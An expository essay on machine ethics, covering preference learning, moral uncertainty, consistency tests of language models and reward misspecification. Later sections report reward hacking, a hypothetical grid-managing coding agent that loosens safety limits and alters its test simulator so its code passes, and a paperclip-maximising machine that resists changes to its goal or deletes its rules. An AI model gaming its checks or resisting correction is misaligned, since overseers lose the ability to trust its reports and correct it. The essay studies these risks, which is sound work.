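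Joe Horton describes a case that no single ranking of the options can fit. A building is about to collapse on two children. A bystander has three options: do nothing, save one child and lose both arms, or save both children and lose both arms. Doing nothing seems permissible, because saving either child would mean losing both arms. Saving only one seems wrong, because he could save the other without further injury. But if he could reach only one child, saving that child would be permissible and heroic.

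Suppose the permissible options are always the highest-ranked ones available. When the rescuer can reach only one child, doing nothing and saving one are both permissible, so they must be tied. When he can reach both, doing nothing is permissible but saving only one is not, so the same ranking must also place doing nothing higher, which is impossible if the two are tied.

Schefflerian utilitarianism handles the case well with its two scores. We can count each child's life as 1 and the loss of both arms as 0.5, which the second score multiplies by ten.

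| Option | Others' welfare | Everyone's welfare, with the agent's multiplied by ten |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Save one child | 1 | −4 |
| Save both children | 2 | −3 |

Saving both people beats saving one on both scores, so saving one is wrong whenever the bystander can save both. Neither saving both nor doing nothing beats the other on both scores, so either is permissible. If saving both is impossible, saving one becomes permissible. A computer could easily apply this test, but the test only rules out options, and the bystander is free to choose any that remain.

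### Judgement without a formula

A procedure that gives each option two scores still relies on a formula, and in *Virtue and Reason* (1979) John McDowell argued that no set of rules could capture what a good person knows about how to live. However subtle the rules, there would be cases where applying them mechanically would seem wrong. A programmer could add an exception each time, but someone would first have to notice that the case needed one. For McDowell, noticing this is a large part of moral judgement, so rules can never replace that judgement.

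Mill agreed that practical rules always have exceptions, but thought that utility could decide when to make them. McDowell's followers can reply that people also need judgement to apply a principle such as "maximise happiness", because they must decide what counts as happiness. Arvan, in *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics*, turns this into a problem for programmers. If they define every moral term strictly, the machine's behaviour will seem rigid and inhuman. In the film *I, Robot*, a robot saves a detective from a car crash and leaves a child because the detective's chance of survival is higher. If programmers leave the terms loose, the machine may find interpretations that justify terrible acts. If it learns the terms from human behaviour, it is likely to learn human failings too. Arvan thinks a machine could avoid this problem by simulating possible futures and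 negotiating over what the terms should mean, as he believes people do.

Jonathan Dancy's particularism is the view that moral judgement does not depend on general principles, because a consideration that favours an act in one case may not favour it in another. For example, having borrowed a book from a friend is normally a reason to return it to him, but not if the borrower learns that the friend stole it from a library.

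Dancy's argument works against fixed weights, but not against functions in general. Let *x* be 1 if she borrowed the book from him and 0 otherwise, and let *y* be 1 if he stole it and 0 otherwise. Scoring the return of the book as 5*x* − 5*xy* gives 5 in the ordinary case and 0 when he stole it. The product *xy* lets one fact cancel the importance of another. Dancy could answer that the list of such interactions never ends. Nobody could then write the function down, but a person or machine might still learn from experience to approximate it.

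### Weapons that follow rules

In 2015, Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued against autonomous weapons on the grounds that moral judgement cannot be codified. John Danaher sets out their reasoning in *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015). They argue that machines run on instructions that programmers specify, so a machine can exercise moral judgement only if people can codify it. They claim that nobody can, and conclude that machines cannot exercise moral judgement.

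Purves and colleagues concede that a machine might still make fewer mistakes of other kinds, such as misidentifying a target or firing too late. Danaher imagines a soldier with sound moral judgement who attacks the wrong target 20% of the time, and a machine with no moral judgement that does so 5% of the time. Purves and colleagues reply that the machine would still not act for the right reasons. They compare it to a sociopath who obeys the laws of war without caring about anyone.

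Many people would be uneasy about an army of obedient sociopaths, but civilians near the target have a strong interest in the lower error rate. Purves and colleagues accept that a large enough advantage could outweigh their own objection. Acting for the right reasons is also different from choosing the right act, so a machine that never acted for the right reasons could still make the same choices as the best human judge.

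### Ethics as personal

In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) argues that a machine would not be a moral adviser even if its answers were perfect. He imagines a man called Adam, whose father, Zack, is in a coma. If treatment stops, Zack will probably die, and his organs could save three people. If it continues, he will probably live another ten years in worse health. Adam consults an app that accurately predicts what a panel of ethicists would advise, follows its advice, and sleeps soundly.

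Sparrow thinks Adam's reasoning is a caricature of moral thought. Adam could use an app to calculate mortgage payments without being shallow, because anyone could do that sum for him. But the decision about Zack is Adam's own, and if he later feels remorse, it will be for what he did, not for what the app calculated. Drawing on the philosopher Raimond Gaita, Sparrow adds that the weight of moral advice depends partly on the adviser's life. Advice from someone who has sat at a parent's bedside can help in ways that the same words printed on a tea towel cannot. A machine has no such life, and Sparrow doubts that we could ever make sense of the idea that it felt remorse.

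If Sparrow is right, a better forecast could not relieve Adam of his decision, but that does not show that the app's answer is wrong. Sparrow holds that a person can answer a moral dilemma wrongly, and he allows that information from a machine may help, as a book might. Adam could use the app to find a consideration he had missed, and then think hard about it. Sparrow's objection is strongest when people hand over their own moral decisions, and weaker when an ambulance service has to decide in seconds which of two strangers to reach first.

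### What preference scores leave out

According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), the dominant approach to giving machines human values defines those values as preferences. Tasioulas criticises the computer scientist Stuart Russell for treating the fulfilment of human preferences as the whole of morality. He argues that, on this view, it could be right to feed a few Christians to the lions if enough Roman spectators wanted to watch. Preferences may also rest on prejudice, false information or adaptation to oppression.

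A defender can count only the preferences people would have if they were well informed and free of prejudice. Harsanyi, for example, excluded sadistic preferences from his sum. But someone then has to decide which preferences to exclude, and they cannot do so from the preferences alone. Tasioulas holds that asking what we ought to prefer is a central part of ethics. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Why AI Needs Aristotle* makes a similar criticism and proposes Aristotle's ethics as a better framework.

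Tasioulas also thinks it matters how a decision is made. A patient with suspected cancer mainly wants the most accurate diagnosis, whether it comes from a doctor or a machine. A convicted criminal may reasonably care about having a human judge, even if a machine's sentences would be less biased. Tasioulas's earlier *First Steps Towards an Ethics of Robots and Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of mercy. When several sentences are reasonable, a judge who chooses the lightest shows the offender mercy, as one person to another. A consequentializer could add points for having a human judge, but a machine that gave those points enough weight would decline to pass the sentence.

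### Learning without stated principles

*First Steps* argues that the prospects for expert moral machines depend on which account of morality is correct. They look good if morality comes down to one principle and difficult calculations, but poor if it requires a feeling for each situation that no general principle supplies. Peter Railton's work suggests that the prospects in the second case may be better than they look. Railton argues that moral intuitions are often products of learning, and that the emotions behind them adjust with experience, whereas Greene's camera analogy suggests that they are fixed. Children learn to speak grammatically long before anyone explains grammar to them, and experienced drivers sense danger that they could not describe in rules. Railton thinks that people can acquire moral sensitivity in a similar way, and that machines might too, by learning from many cases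 how harm, intention and trust matter.

Danaher objected in 2015 that Purves and colleagues overlooked machine learning, and language models have since made this objection much stronger. A model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. The text includes moral principles, along with novels, court judgements and family arguments, but nobody instructs the model to apply the principles. A model trained this way can explain why a stolen book should go back to the library, although its programmers codified a method of learning rather than moral judgement. Companies often train their models further on written principles, so a finished assistant is a less clear example.

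Purves and colleagues could reply that a trained model is a code, since it consists of a long list of numbers and fixed rules for calculating with them. But if a model's moral judgement were good, the model would then codify good judgement, and their second premise would be false. If "codify" instead means stating principles that a person could understand and apply, the second premise may well be true, but the first is false, because a machine does not need such principles. The argument needs "codify" to mean the same thing in both premises, and neither meaning makes both premises secure.

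McDowell's own claim is about principles that people could state, so a model that judged every case well would not refute it. Such a model would also give only limited support to continuity, because the numbers it calculates for possible next words measure how likely those words are, not how good their consequences would be. It could match a wise person's judgements without ranking outcomes, although researchers can separately test whether its choices reveal consistent preferences.

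Without stated principles, however, it is hard to know how a model will judge an unfamiliar case. An inspector who reads a rule against returning stolen goods to a thief knows what to expect before the case arises. If the model has learned its judgement instead, inspectors have to test it on cases and decide whether each answer is good. They can spot the inherited human failings Arvan describes only where their own judgement is better than that of the people whose writing trained the model.

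## Learning an objective from human moral judgements

Designers who cannot write down a moral function can try to learn one from people's judgements. In inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described in 2000, an algorithm infers a reward function that would explain someone's observed behaviour. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models, people compare a system's outputs and an algorithm infers the reward function from their choices. Either way, the designer assumes a weak form of continuity, namely that people's judgements fit a function, apart from some errors, and that a machine can maximise that function more reliably than they do.

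The Moral Machine, an online survey published in 2018, was an early source of moral judgements for machines to learn from. It asked people around the world whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2025) describes a plan in which researchers use surveys like this one to collect people's judgements about simulated cases, infer a reward function for each person, and combine these into one function for the machine to maximise. But answers to the Moral Machine differed systematically between cultures, and people can be mistaken even when they agree. Gabriel points out that designers who learn values from data must still decide whose behaviour to include, for example whether to leave out sociopaths, and that they cannot find the answer in the data.

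### From comparisons to a reward function

The standard preference model gives the probability that a person will choose option A over option B as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(U(A) − U(B))))

where U is the score of each option and β measures how reliably the person chooses the higher score. If β is 0, the person might as well toss a coin, and if β is very large, the person almost always picks the better option. With β at 1, someone picks the better option 73% of the time when the scores differ by one point, 88% when they differ by two and 95% when they differ by three.

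Getting from comparisons to a trained system takes four steps.

1. Show people pairs of options, such as two answers to the same question, and record which they prefer.
2. Choose a form for U, such as a weighted sum or a neural network, with numbers that an algorithm can adjust.
3. Adjust those numbers until the formula gives the highest possible probability to the choices people made.
4. Use U as the reward function and train the system to produce high-scoring outputs.

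Suppose people prefer A to B 88% of the time and B to C 73% of the time. The gaps in score are then two points and one point, so A is three points above C, and the formula predicts that people will prefer A to C 95% of the time. The method is useful because it can predict this without anyone being asked to compare A and C, but it works only if all three options lie on one scale. If people prefer C to A, as in the circular choices that Voorhoeve's rule can produce, no set of scores can fit all three preferences.

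In this formula, a person and a perfect maximiser can have the same U and differ only in β. The formula therefore assumes continuity, because it treats every departure from the maximum as random error. Real errors are often systematic, and we cannot separate a person's errors from their values by observing their choices alone. If we multiply β and every score by −1, all the probabilities stay the same. Someone who reliably chooses what she values therefore behaves exactly like someone with the opposite values who reliably chooses what she likes least. Designers reasonably rule out the second description by assuming that β is positive, but the same ambiguity arises in ordinary cases. A man who smokes may value cigarettes more than his health, or he may value his health more and fail to act on it.

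*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests assuming that people use their limited time and attention sensibly. An algorithm could then treat a decision that someone made after long thought as better evidence of their values than a hasty one.

Combining many people's answers creates another ambiguity. If 60 out of 100 people prefer A, the formula sets the gap at about 0.4 points, the same as for one hesitant person who chose A 60% of the time. But the 60 people may like A only slightly better while the other 40 consider it a serious wrong, and the fitted score doesn't reflect this difference.

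### One life against any number of migraines

A function can fit every answer a person has given and still be wrong about the next one. Suppose a woman always chooses to save one life rather than prevent 10, 1,000 or 100,000 migraines. A designer fits an additive function in which each migraine prevented scores 1 and saving the life scores an unknown weight L. With β at 0.0001, the probability that she saves the life rather than prevent *n* migraines is

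P(life) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.0001(L − *n*)))

The table compares two possible weights.

| Migraines | Her answer | P(life) if L is 150,000 | P(life) if L is 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Save the life | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | Save the life | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 100,000 | Save the life | 99.3% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 million | Never asked | Under 0.1% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 billion | Never asked | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

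Both weights fit her three answers almost perfectly, but they give opposite predictions for a million migraines. Her answers set a minimum for L but no maximum, since a larger L always fits at least slightly better. The designer has to limit L somehow, perhaps by penalising large weights, and that technical decision determines how many migraines outweigh a life.

If the woman believes that trivial harms never outweigh a death, both functions are wrong about a billion migraines. Asking her about a million migraines would raise the minimum for L, but with any finite weight, some larger number of migraines would still outweigh the death. The additive form therefore assumes full rather than limited aggregation, whatever she answers.

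If the value of preventing migraines instead rises towards a ceiling below the value of a life, the function fits the woman's answers and never reverses. If the value is the natural logarithm of the number of migraines, preventing 100,000 scores only 11.5 points. With the life at 23 points, the reversal comes at about 9.7 billion migraines, more than one for every person alive. That reversal might never matter in practice, but it comes from the designer's choice of curve, not the woman's answers. A neural network can learn many kinds of curve, so three answers tell us even less about what it will do at a million migraines.

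The designer could ask whether any number of migraines would be enough. In the surveys on aggregation, which included this question, many people answered that no number would be. A method that accepts only comparisons between two specified options cannot record this answer.

### Machines that remain uncertain

Stuart Russell proposed in *Human Compatible* (2019) that machines should aim to satisfy human preferences while remaining uncertain what those preferences are, and should treat human behaviour as evidence about them. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues had earlier described this as a game in which a person and a machine both try to maximise the person's reward function, but only the person knows what it is.

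In this game, a machine can have good reason to ask before acting. Suppose it has to choose between preventing a million migraines and saving the life. It thinks there is a 70% chance that the woman would prefer preventing the migraines, which would make that option 10 points better than saving the life, and a 30% chance that she would reject the trade, which would make it 15 points worse. Preventing the migraines without asking has an expected advantage of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15 = 2.5 points over saving the life. If the machine asks and does what she wants, the expected advantage is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 points. Asking is worthwhile if its drawbacks amount to less than 4.5 points. Similarly, the machine should normally let her switch it off, because her reaching for the switch is evidence that it is doing something she doesn't want. A machine that was certain L was 150,000 would expect to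 gain nothing from asking her or from letting her switch it off.

This improves on a fixed weight, but the benefit depends on which objective functions the machine considers. If it is uncertain only about the size of L, every function it considers is additive, so enough migraines will outweigh L under all of them. The machine then has no reason to ask. To prevent this, the designer would have to make it uncertain about whether to add harms at all.

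People may also be unsure what they prefer. Szabo and Modgil object that Russell's approach assumes people know their preferences from the outset. They imagine an assistant helping Sally plan a holiday. Sally leans towards Malaga because of its lower carbon footprint. The assistant reminds her that she usually looks for good-value hotels, which would favour Lanzarote. She decides that the footprint matters more this time because she will spend little time in her room. The conversation helped her form a preference, as a talk with a friend might, but a less scrupulous assistant could have used it to steer her.

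### Whether preferences are the right target

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, agrees that a machine should not presume to know what people want, but objects to using preferences as the target at all. A preference ranks one option above another without giving the reason, and we need the reason to extend the judgement to a new case. The woman would have given the same three answers whether she thought trivial harms could never outweigh a death or only that the migraines she was offered were too few to outweigh one.

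Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead model a decision in three stages. A person evaluates the options by several standards, such as honesty and kindness, weighs those standards against one another as far as possible, and then chooses, sometimes without ranking every option.

They also think that researchers misdescribe the data. An annotator who picks the answer that better follows the instructions is judging the quality of the answer, not how much it would improve anyone's life, so adding up such judgements does not necessarily measure welfare. In one of their examples, people say whether they would enjoy using a language model that writes copyrighted stories. If most say yes, the total may be a fair estimate of their enjoyment, but it leaves out the copyright holders, to whom a contractualist might give a veto.

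Reward functions in particular often fail to account for past events, because each reward usually depends only on the current state and action. Giving a man £20 therefore earns the same reward whether or not the giver promised it to him last week. A designer can add the promise to the description of the state, but has to know in advance which past events will matter. Preferences also change over time, so an assistant that works with someone for years needs a standard other than her preferences to decide whether to serve the ones she has now or the ones she will have later.

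Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose replacing preferences with standards that suit a machine's role and that the people affected would negotiate. A general-purpose assistant should behave as a good assistant would, for example by helping the student who cannot choose between teaching and surgery to think about the decision, without pretending to know which is better. They accept that a single score may be adequate for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people are willing to trade quality against cost.

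Their proposal changes the purpose of the data more than the way a machine learns. Designers would probably still ask people which of two responses was more like a good assistant's, and fit a score to the answers. If that score were additive, it would make the same mistake about the migraines. The advantage is that people can state a standard and argue about it, so they have a chance to notice the mistake before the machine acts on it.

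### Weighting several moral theories

People disagree about standards too. One response is to give a machine several moral theories and weight each by its credence, which is either someone's degree of confidence in the theory or the share of people who accept it. If theory *t* has credence *c*(*t*) and gives action *a* the score *t*(*a*), the machine chooses the action with the highest value of

Σ *c*(*t*) × *t*(*a*)

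where the credences add up to 1. Philosophers call this maximising expected choiceworthiness. The arithmetic is the same as in an outcome-maximising procedure, but the sum runs over theories rather than outcomes, and a deontological theory's scores need not depend on outcomes.

Szabo and Modgil argue that the credence given to each moral theory should depend on the situation. Their example is a firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under blockade. The robot can save either an unconscious patient in one room or a stock of insulin in another, which dozens of diabetics may need if the blockade continues. Utilitarianism has a credence of 0.6, and under it saving the insulin scores 1 and saving the patient scores 0. Deontology has a credence of 0.4, and under it saving the insulin scores 0 and saving the patient scores 3, because of a rule to help anyone in immediate danger.

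The robot has too little time and computing power to forecast the blockade reliably. Szabo and Modgil therefore multiply the credence in utilitarianism by 0.1 when scoring the insulin, then rescale the two credences to add up to 1.

| Option | Original credences | Adjusted credences |
|---|---|---|
| Save the insulin | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 | 0.13 × 1 + 0.87 × 0 = 0.13 |
| Save the patient | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 |

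The robot saves the patient in both columns, so the adjustment doesn't change this decision. It would change the decision if the patient's deontology score were 1 instead of 3, because the patient's total would then be 0.4, which is below 0.6 but above 0.13.

The adjustment can also override a unanimous verdict. In another version, the theories are act utilitarianism, which scores the insulin 1 and the patient 0, and a two-level theory, which follows rules where it has them and scores the insulin 4 and the patient 3. The two-level theory has a simple rule about saving lives that needs no forecast, so its credence rises from 0.4 to 0.87 when the robot scores the patient. The insulin gets 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2 and the patient gets 0.13 × 0 + 0.87 × 3 ≈ 2.61. The robot therefore saves the patient, although both theories recommend the insulin.

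Szabo and Modgil prove that a broad class of such methods can do this, and argue that it is not a defect. They compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses when someone combines the groups. In their example, women had a higher admission rate than men in each department of the University of California, Berkeley, but a lower rate overall, because more of them applied to departments that were hard to get into. The comparison seems to count against their argument, because the combined figure at Berkeley was misleading. This suggests that the robot should trust the two theories where they agree.

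Lowering the credence in utilitarianism also seems to be the wrong correction, because a poor forecast is a reason to doubt the forecast rather than the moral theory. A utilitarian who did not know how long the blockade would last would already give the insulin a lower expected score.

Szabo and Modgil do not specify where the scores come from. They also acknowledge the problem of fanaticism, in which a theory with a very low credence determines the choice because its scores are very large. Suppose a machine has a credence of 99% in Voorhoeve's rule and 1% in the full sum, on which a million migraines are as bad as one death. It must choose between saving one life and preventing a billion migraines. The full sum favours preventing the migraines by the equivalent of 999 lives, and Voorhoeve's rule favours saving the life by one. Weighted by credence, these margins are 9.99 and 0.99, so the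 machine prevents the migraines and lets the person die, even though its credence in the full sum is only 1%.

### Consistency in language models

Language models learn from human writing and often from human comparisons. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a single function fits such models' choices. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They then fitted a score to each outcome using a model closely related to the standard preference model. Larger models were more consistent, and in the largest, the chance that preferences among three outcomes formed a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A) was below 1%. When the largest models answered open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, they named the option with the highest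 fitted score more than 60% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues also estimated how models trade lives in different countries, using curves of the form U(*N*) = *a* ln(*N*) + *b* for *N* lives. On such a curve, going from 10 lives to 100 adds as much utility as going from 100 to 1,000, so these models did not value lives in proportion to their number. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, appeared to treat one Japanese life as equal to about ten American ones.

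Mazeika and colleagues made the models choose between two outcomes. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that the ranking of countries did not replicate when a model could also answer that it was indifferent. The study also put survey questions to five leading models of the time and changed only the layout, for example by listing the answers in reverse order. This often shifted the answers by more than the typical difference between countries in human surveys. Mazeika and colleagues had reduced this problem by presenting each pair in both orders and averaging, but a forced choice can still turn a very slight preference into an exchange rate between lives.

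Even a stable ranking may not affect what a model does in other tasks. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted scores to the choices of seven newer models, and the scores predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations as competition entries. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Other language models judged the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake.

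| Comparison | Share of decided contests won by the first version |
|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranked high, against one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| Instructions that urge effort, against instructions that don't | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer, against "a skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

Urging the models to try harder had a large effect, so they could evidently do better work. They also responded to what the sponsor would fund, at least when it was harmful. But their own rankings made almost no difference to how well they worked. The as-if claim therefore held when models chose between outcomes, but the fitted function did not predict how well they worked to bring those outcomes about. This result does not show that the rankings are meaningless, since a professional translator might also do equally good work for a charity she loves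 and one she finds dull.

Other tests use numbers instead of choices. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) studies systems in which a language model turns a person's description of what they want into numerical values. If a model values one flat at $1,500 a month and another at $1,300, it should also say that $200 a month would compensate the person for taking the worse one. The paper tested whether a single stable function that assigns dollar values could reproduce models' average answers, and found them inconsistent.

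Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, looked for contradictions in the moral reasoning of three small open language models. They wrote 36 prompts, asking about each of four scenarios in three ways from each of three angles: deontological, utilitarian and virtue-ethical. Each model answered every prompt. They then translated the answers into formal logic, with help from another language model, and compared answers to the same scenario from the same angle.

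Nokhiz and colleagues report contradiction rates of up to 78%, but that rate comes from a single scenario, in which someone tells a mother with dementia that her dead husband is at the shop. Seven of the nine pairs of answers about it conflicted. Across all the scenarios, 19 of 108 pairs did, or about 18%. Some of these conflicts are doubtful. In one pair about the mother, a model answered first that the right choice depended on motives and consequences, and then that it depended on weighing honesty against harm. Nokhiz and colleagues counted this as a conflict, though a thoughtful person could say both. A pair about library funding is more convincing, because the model called it morally correct to fund small branches in one answer and possibly justifiable to favour busy ones in the other. All three models tested were far weaker than the best available in 2026, so the rates are weak evidence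 about how often the best models contradict themselves.

Nokhiz and colleagues conclude that a model has to be consistent before anyone can align it with human values. Consistency would make a model easier to predict, but it isn't evidence that the model's values are right. The additive function for migraines is consistent, and so would be a model that always valued Japanese lives above American ones.

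Mazeika and colleagues therefore tried to replace a model's values as well as measure them. They retrained it to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, whose members had profiles drawn from US census data. This reduced the model's political bias, including in scenarios outside the training data. The experiment showed that researchers can change a model's fitted values, but it did not show that the new values were the public's, because no real citizens took part.

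## What happens when a wrong objective is maximised

An objective a machine learns from people will probably be wrong somewhere, just as the additive function was wrong about a billion migraines. Researchers call the objective a machine optimises its proxy objective. They use the term misspecification for any difference between the proxy and what the machine's designers want. A small misspecification may do little harm while a machine evaluates only ordinary options. A more capable machine evaluates many more options, so it is more likely to find one that scores well only because of the mistake.

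### Paperclips and golems

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a superintelligence, an intellect far better than the best human brains in practically every field, whose only goal was to make as many paperclips as possible. It would turn first the Earth and then growing regions of space into paperclip factories. It need not dislike anyone to do this, and it would not stop at any number of paperclips, because its goal has no upper limit. It would also resist any attempt to change its goal, because a machine with a different goal would make fewer paperclips.

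Nobody would choose that goal on purpose. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, argued that familiar moral theories would be no better as goals. They imagined a "golem genie" that is extremely powerful and takes its instructions literally. It gives humanity fifty years to hand over a set of moral principles, which it will then enforce throughout the universe. The table gives some of their predictions for an equally powerful and literal machine.

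| Goal | What the machine might do |
|---|---|
| Maximise pleasure | Fill its surroundings with tiny digital minds that repeat one intensely pleasant experience |
| Minimise human suffering | Kill everyone painlessly |
| Satisfy human desires | Rewire people so that all they want is to lie on the ground |
| Pursue some other goal without breaking a list of rules | Delete the rules, or build new machines that lack them |

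These cases involve two kinds of failure. If a designer wants to satisfy the desires people have now, but writes an objective that counts whatever desires they end up with, the objective is misspecified. But a hedonistic utilitarian might agree that a universe full of pleasant digital minds would be the best one possible. The machine has then done what its designer's theory requires, so the case is an objection to hedonism.

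The assumption that a machine will take instructions literally is less plausible now than it was in 2012, because language models usually interpret requests sensibly. But a machine can understand what people meant without having that as its objective, just as a student can know that an exam is supposed to test understanding and still memorise last year's answers.

Muehlhauser and Helm recommended giving such a machine the values people would have if they knew more and had reflected for longer. They admitted that nobody knew how to work out these values, or how similar they would be from person to person.

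### Goodhart's law

The general problem is older than AI. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually quoted in Marilyn Strathern's words from 1997: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". If a call centre pays its staff for short calls, some of them will keep calls short by hanging up on customers.

In machine learning, maximising a wrong objective results in reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines this as optimisation that shifts a system towards outputs with a high proxy reward while making them worse by the true objective. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) cites the standard example, a system that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The system went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

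A proxy can be a good guide to ordinary options and still fail in this way. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a numerical example in which a system can produce three outputs.

| Output | How often the system produces it | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The proxy correctly ranks A above B, which together make up 98% of the outputs. Its only serious mistake concerns C, which is rare. If the system produces several outputs at random and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, more attempts mean stronger optimisation.

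| Number of attempts | Average proxy score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

With four attempts, the system mostly avoids B, so quality improves. With a hundred, it nearly always finds a C. The proxy score rises throughout, so someone who watched only the score would see steady progress.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found a similar pattern in real reward models, the scoring functions that developers fit to human comparisons. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they showed that optimising against an imperfect reward model can eventually lower performance as measured by a better one. This happened both when they trained a system by reinforcement learning and when they kept the highest-scoring of several outputs.

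### How much a safe objective has to specify

Goodhart's law alone does not show that a wrong objective is dangerous, since a boat that goes round in circles harms nobody. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, March 2026) sets out conditions under which a wrong objective would be dangerous.

An objective is consequentialist, in the sense used here, if the reward depends only on the outcome and not on how the machine brought it about. An outcome can be the entire future history of what the machine observes. "Deontological" objectives instead evaluate actions directly, as when a machine learns to copy people. Philosophers use "deontological" differently, since this definition would include a machine that learned to copy burglars.

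In Marklund and colleagues' model, the designer's true reward function gives every outcome a value between −1 and 1, and the designer supplies the machine with a proxy for it. The machine has accurate information about how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The researchers compare the result with two baselines.

- **Contemporary value** is the best true reward the designer could expect from a policy chosen with no information about the environment or the designer's wishes. A robot with an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but leaves the world as it was.
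- **Primordial value** is the best true reward the designer could expect if a highly capable machine maximised an objective unrelated to the designer's wishes. Such a machine would rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary goal, so this value is likely to be close to zero.

A catastrophe is performance below a safety threshold that lies somewhere between these baselines. The designer may set the threshold as high as the contemporary value, in which case leaving things very slightly worse than before would count as a catastrophe. How alarming the result is therefore depends on the threshold.

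In one example, a coding agent manages the software of an electricity grid and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits, which reduces shutdowns, and alters the simulator so that the code still passes. It scores well, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows.

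The designer could easily correct that particular mistake. The theorem concerns how much the designer would have to specify to rule out all such mistakes in advance. It states that a proxy can keep expected performance at or above the threshold only if

information in bits ≥ (1/*p*) × [*T* log₂(*T*/*b*) + (1 − *T*) log₂((1 − *T*)/(1 − *b*))]

Here *T* is the safety threshold, and *b* is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation. Each outcome has an average chance, across possible environments, that a capable machine could bring it about if it tried. The attainability, *p*, is the highest of these averages. The information is how much the proxy reveals about the true reward function. A yes-or-no answer supplies at most one bit.

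Suppose *T* is 0.5, *b* is 0.001 and *p* is one in a million. The expression in square brackets is

0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.001) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.999) ≈ 4.48 − 0.50 = 3.98

Dividing by *p* gives about 4 million bits.

Marklund and colleagues explain the result with a toy case in which every outcome is either safe or unsafe. Suppose Ann has unusual allergies and can safely eat only one dish in 1,000. A friend will order for her at one of a million restaurants, but she doesn't know which one, and no two serve the same dish. She has to give him a ranked list of dishes in advance, and he will order the highest-ranked dish on the menu.

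To have a 50% chance of a safe meal, Ann needs a safe dish to come first for half of the million menus. Picking out a safe dish takes about ten bits, because 2¹⁰ is roughly 1,000. Since only half the menus need a safe dish first, the average is five bits per menu. It doesn't matter which half, which reduces the average to four bits, or 4 million bits for all the menus. If her friend ordered nothing, Ann would be hungry but unharmed.

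### Testing the assumptions

Four million bits is half a megabyte, roughly the text of a novel. Designers who relied on comparisons between two options would need at least four million answers, which would be expensive but possible to collect. Whether the requirement is prohibitive depends mainly on attainability.

| *b* | Attainability | Minimum information when *T* is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 in 100 | 50 bytes |
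| 0.001 | 1 in a million | 0.5 megabytes |
| 0.000001 | 1 in a million | 1.1 megabytes |
| 0.001 | 1 in a trillion | 0.5 terabytes |

Marklund and colleagues think the real figures are far more extreme. They suggest that specifying one complete history might take terabytes, and that the designer might need millions or billions of alternatives in case the first ones proved unattainable. Their claim that a safe objective needs a prohibitive amount of information rests on both these estimates and the theorem.

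The estimates are relevant only if the rewards of different outcomes are independent, as the theorem assumes. Learning that one outcome is good then gives the machine no information about any other. If Ann's list worked this way, a warning about peanuts would not help her friend judge peanut butter. Real preferences are much more regular. For example, a history in which the grid runs smoothly is just as good if a technician logs in a minute later.

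Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version of the theorem, which sorts outcomes into groups. All outcomes in a group have the same reward, but the groups remain independent. The formula is the same, except that *p* is now the chance that the machine can reach a given group. They argue that *p* would still be tiny, using the extreme assumption that the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable.

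The result depends heavily on that assumption. Suppose a group contains a million outcomes, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. If they are attainable only together, *p* is still one in a million and the minimum is still 4 million bits. If they are independent, the chance that at least one is attainable is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%, and the minimum falls to about six bits. A group such as "everybody still has electricity" covers an enormous range of histories, and a capable machine could nearly always reach one of them.

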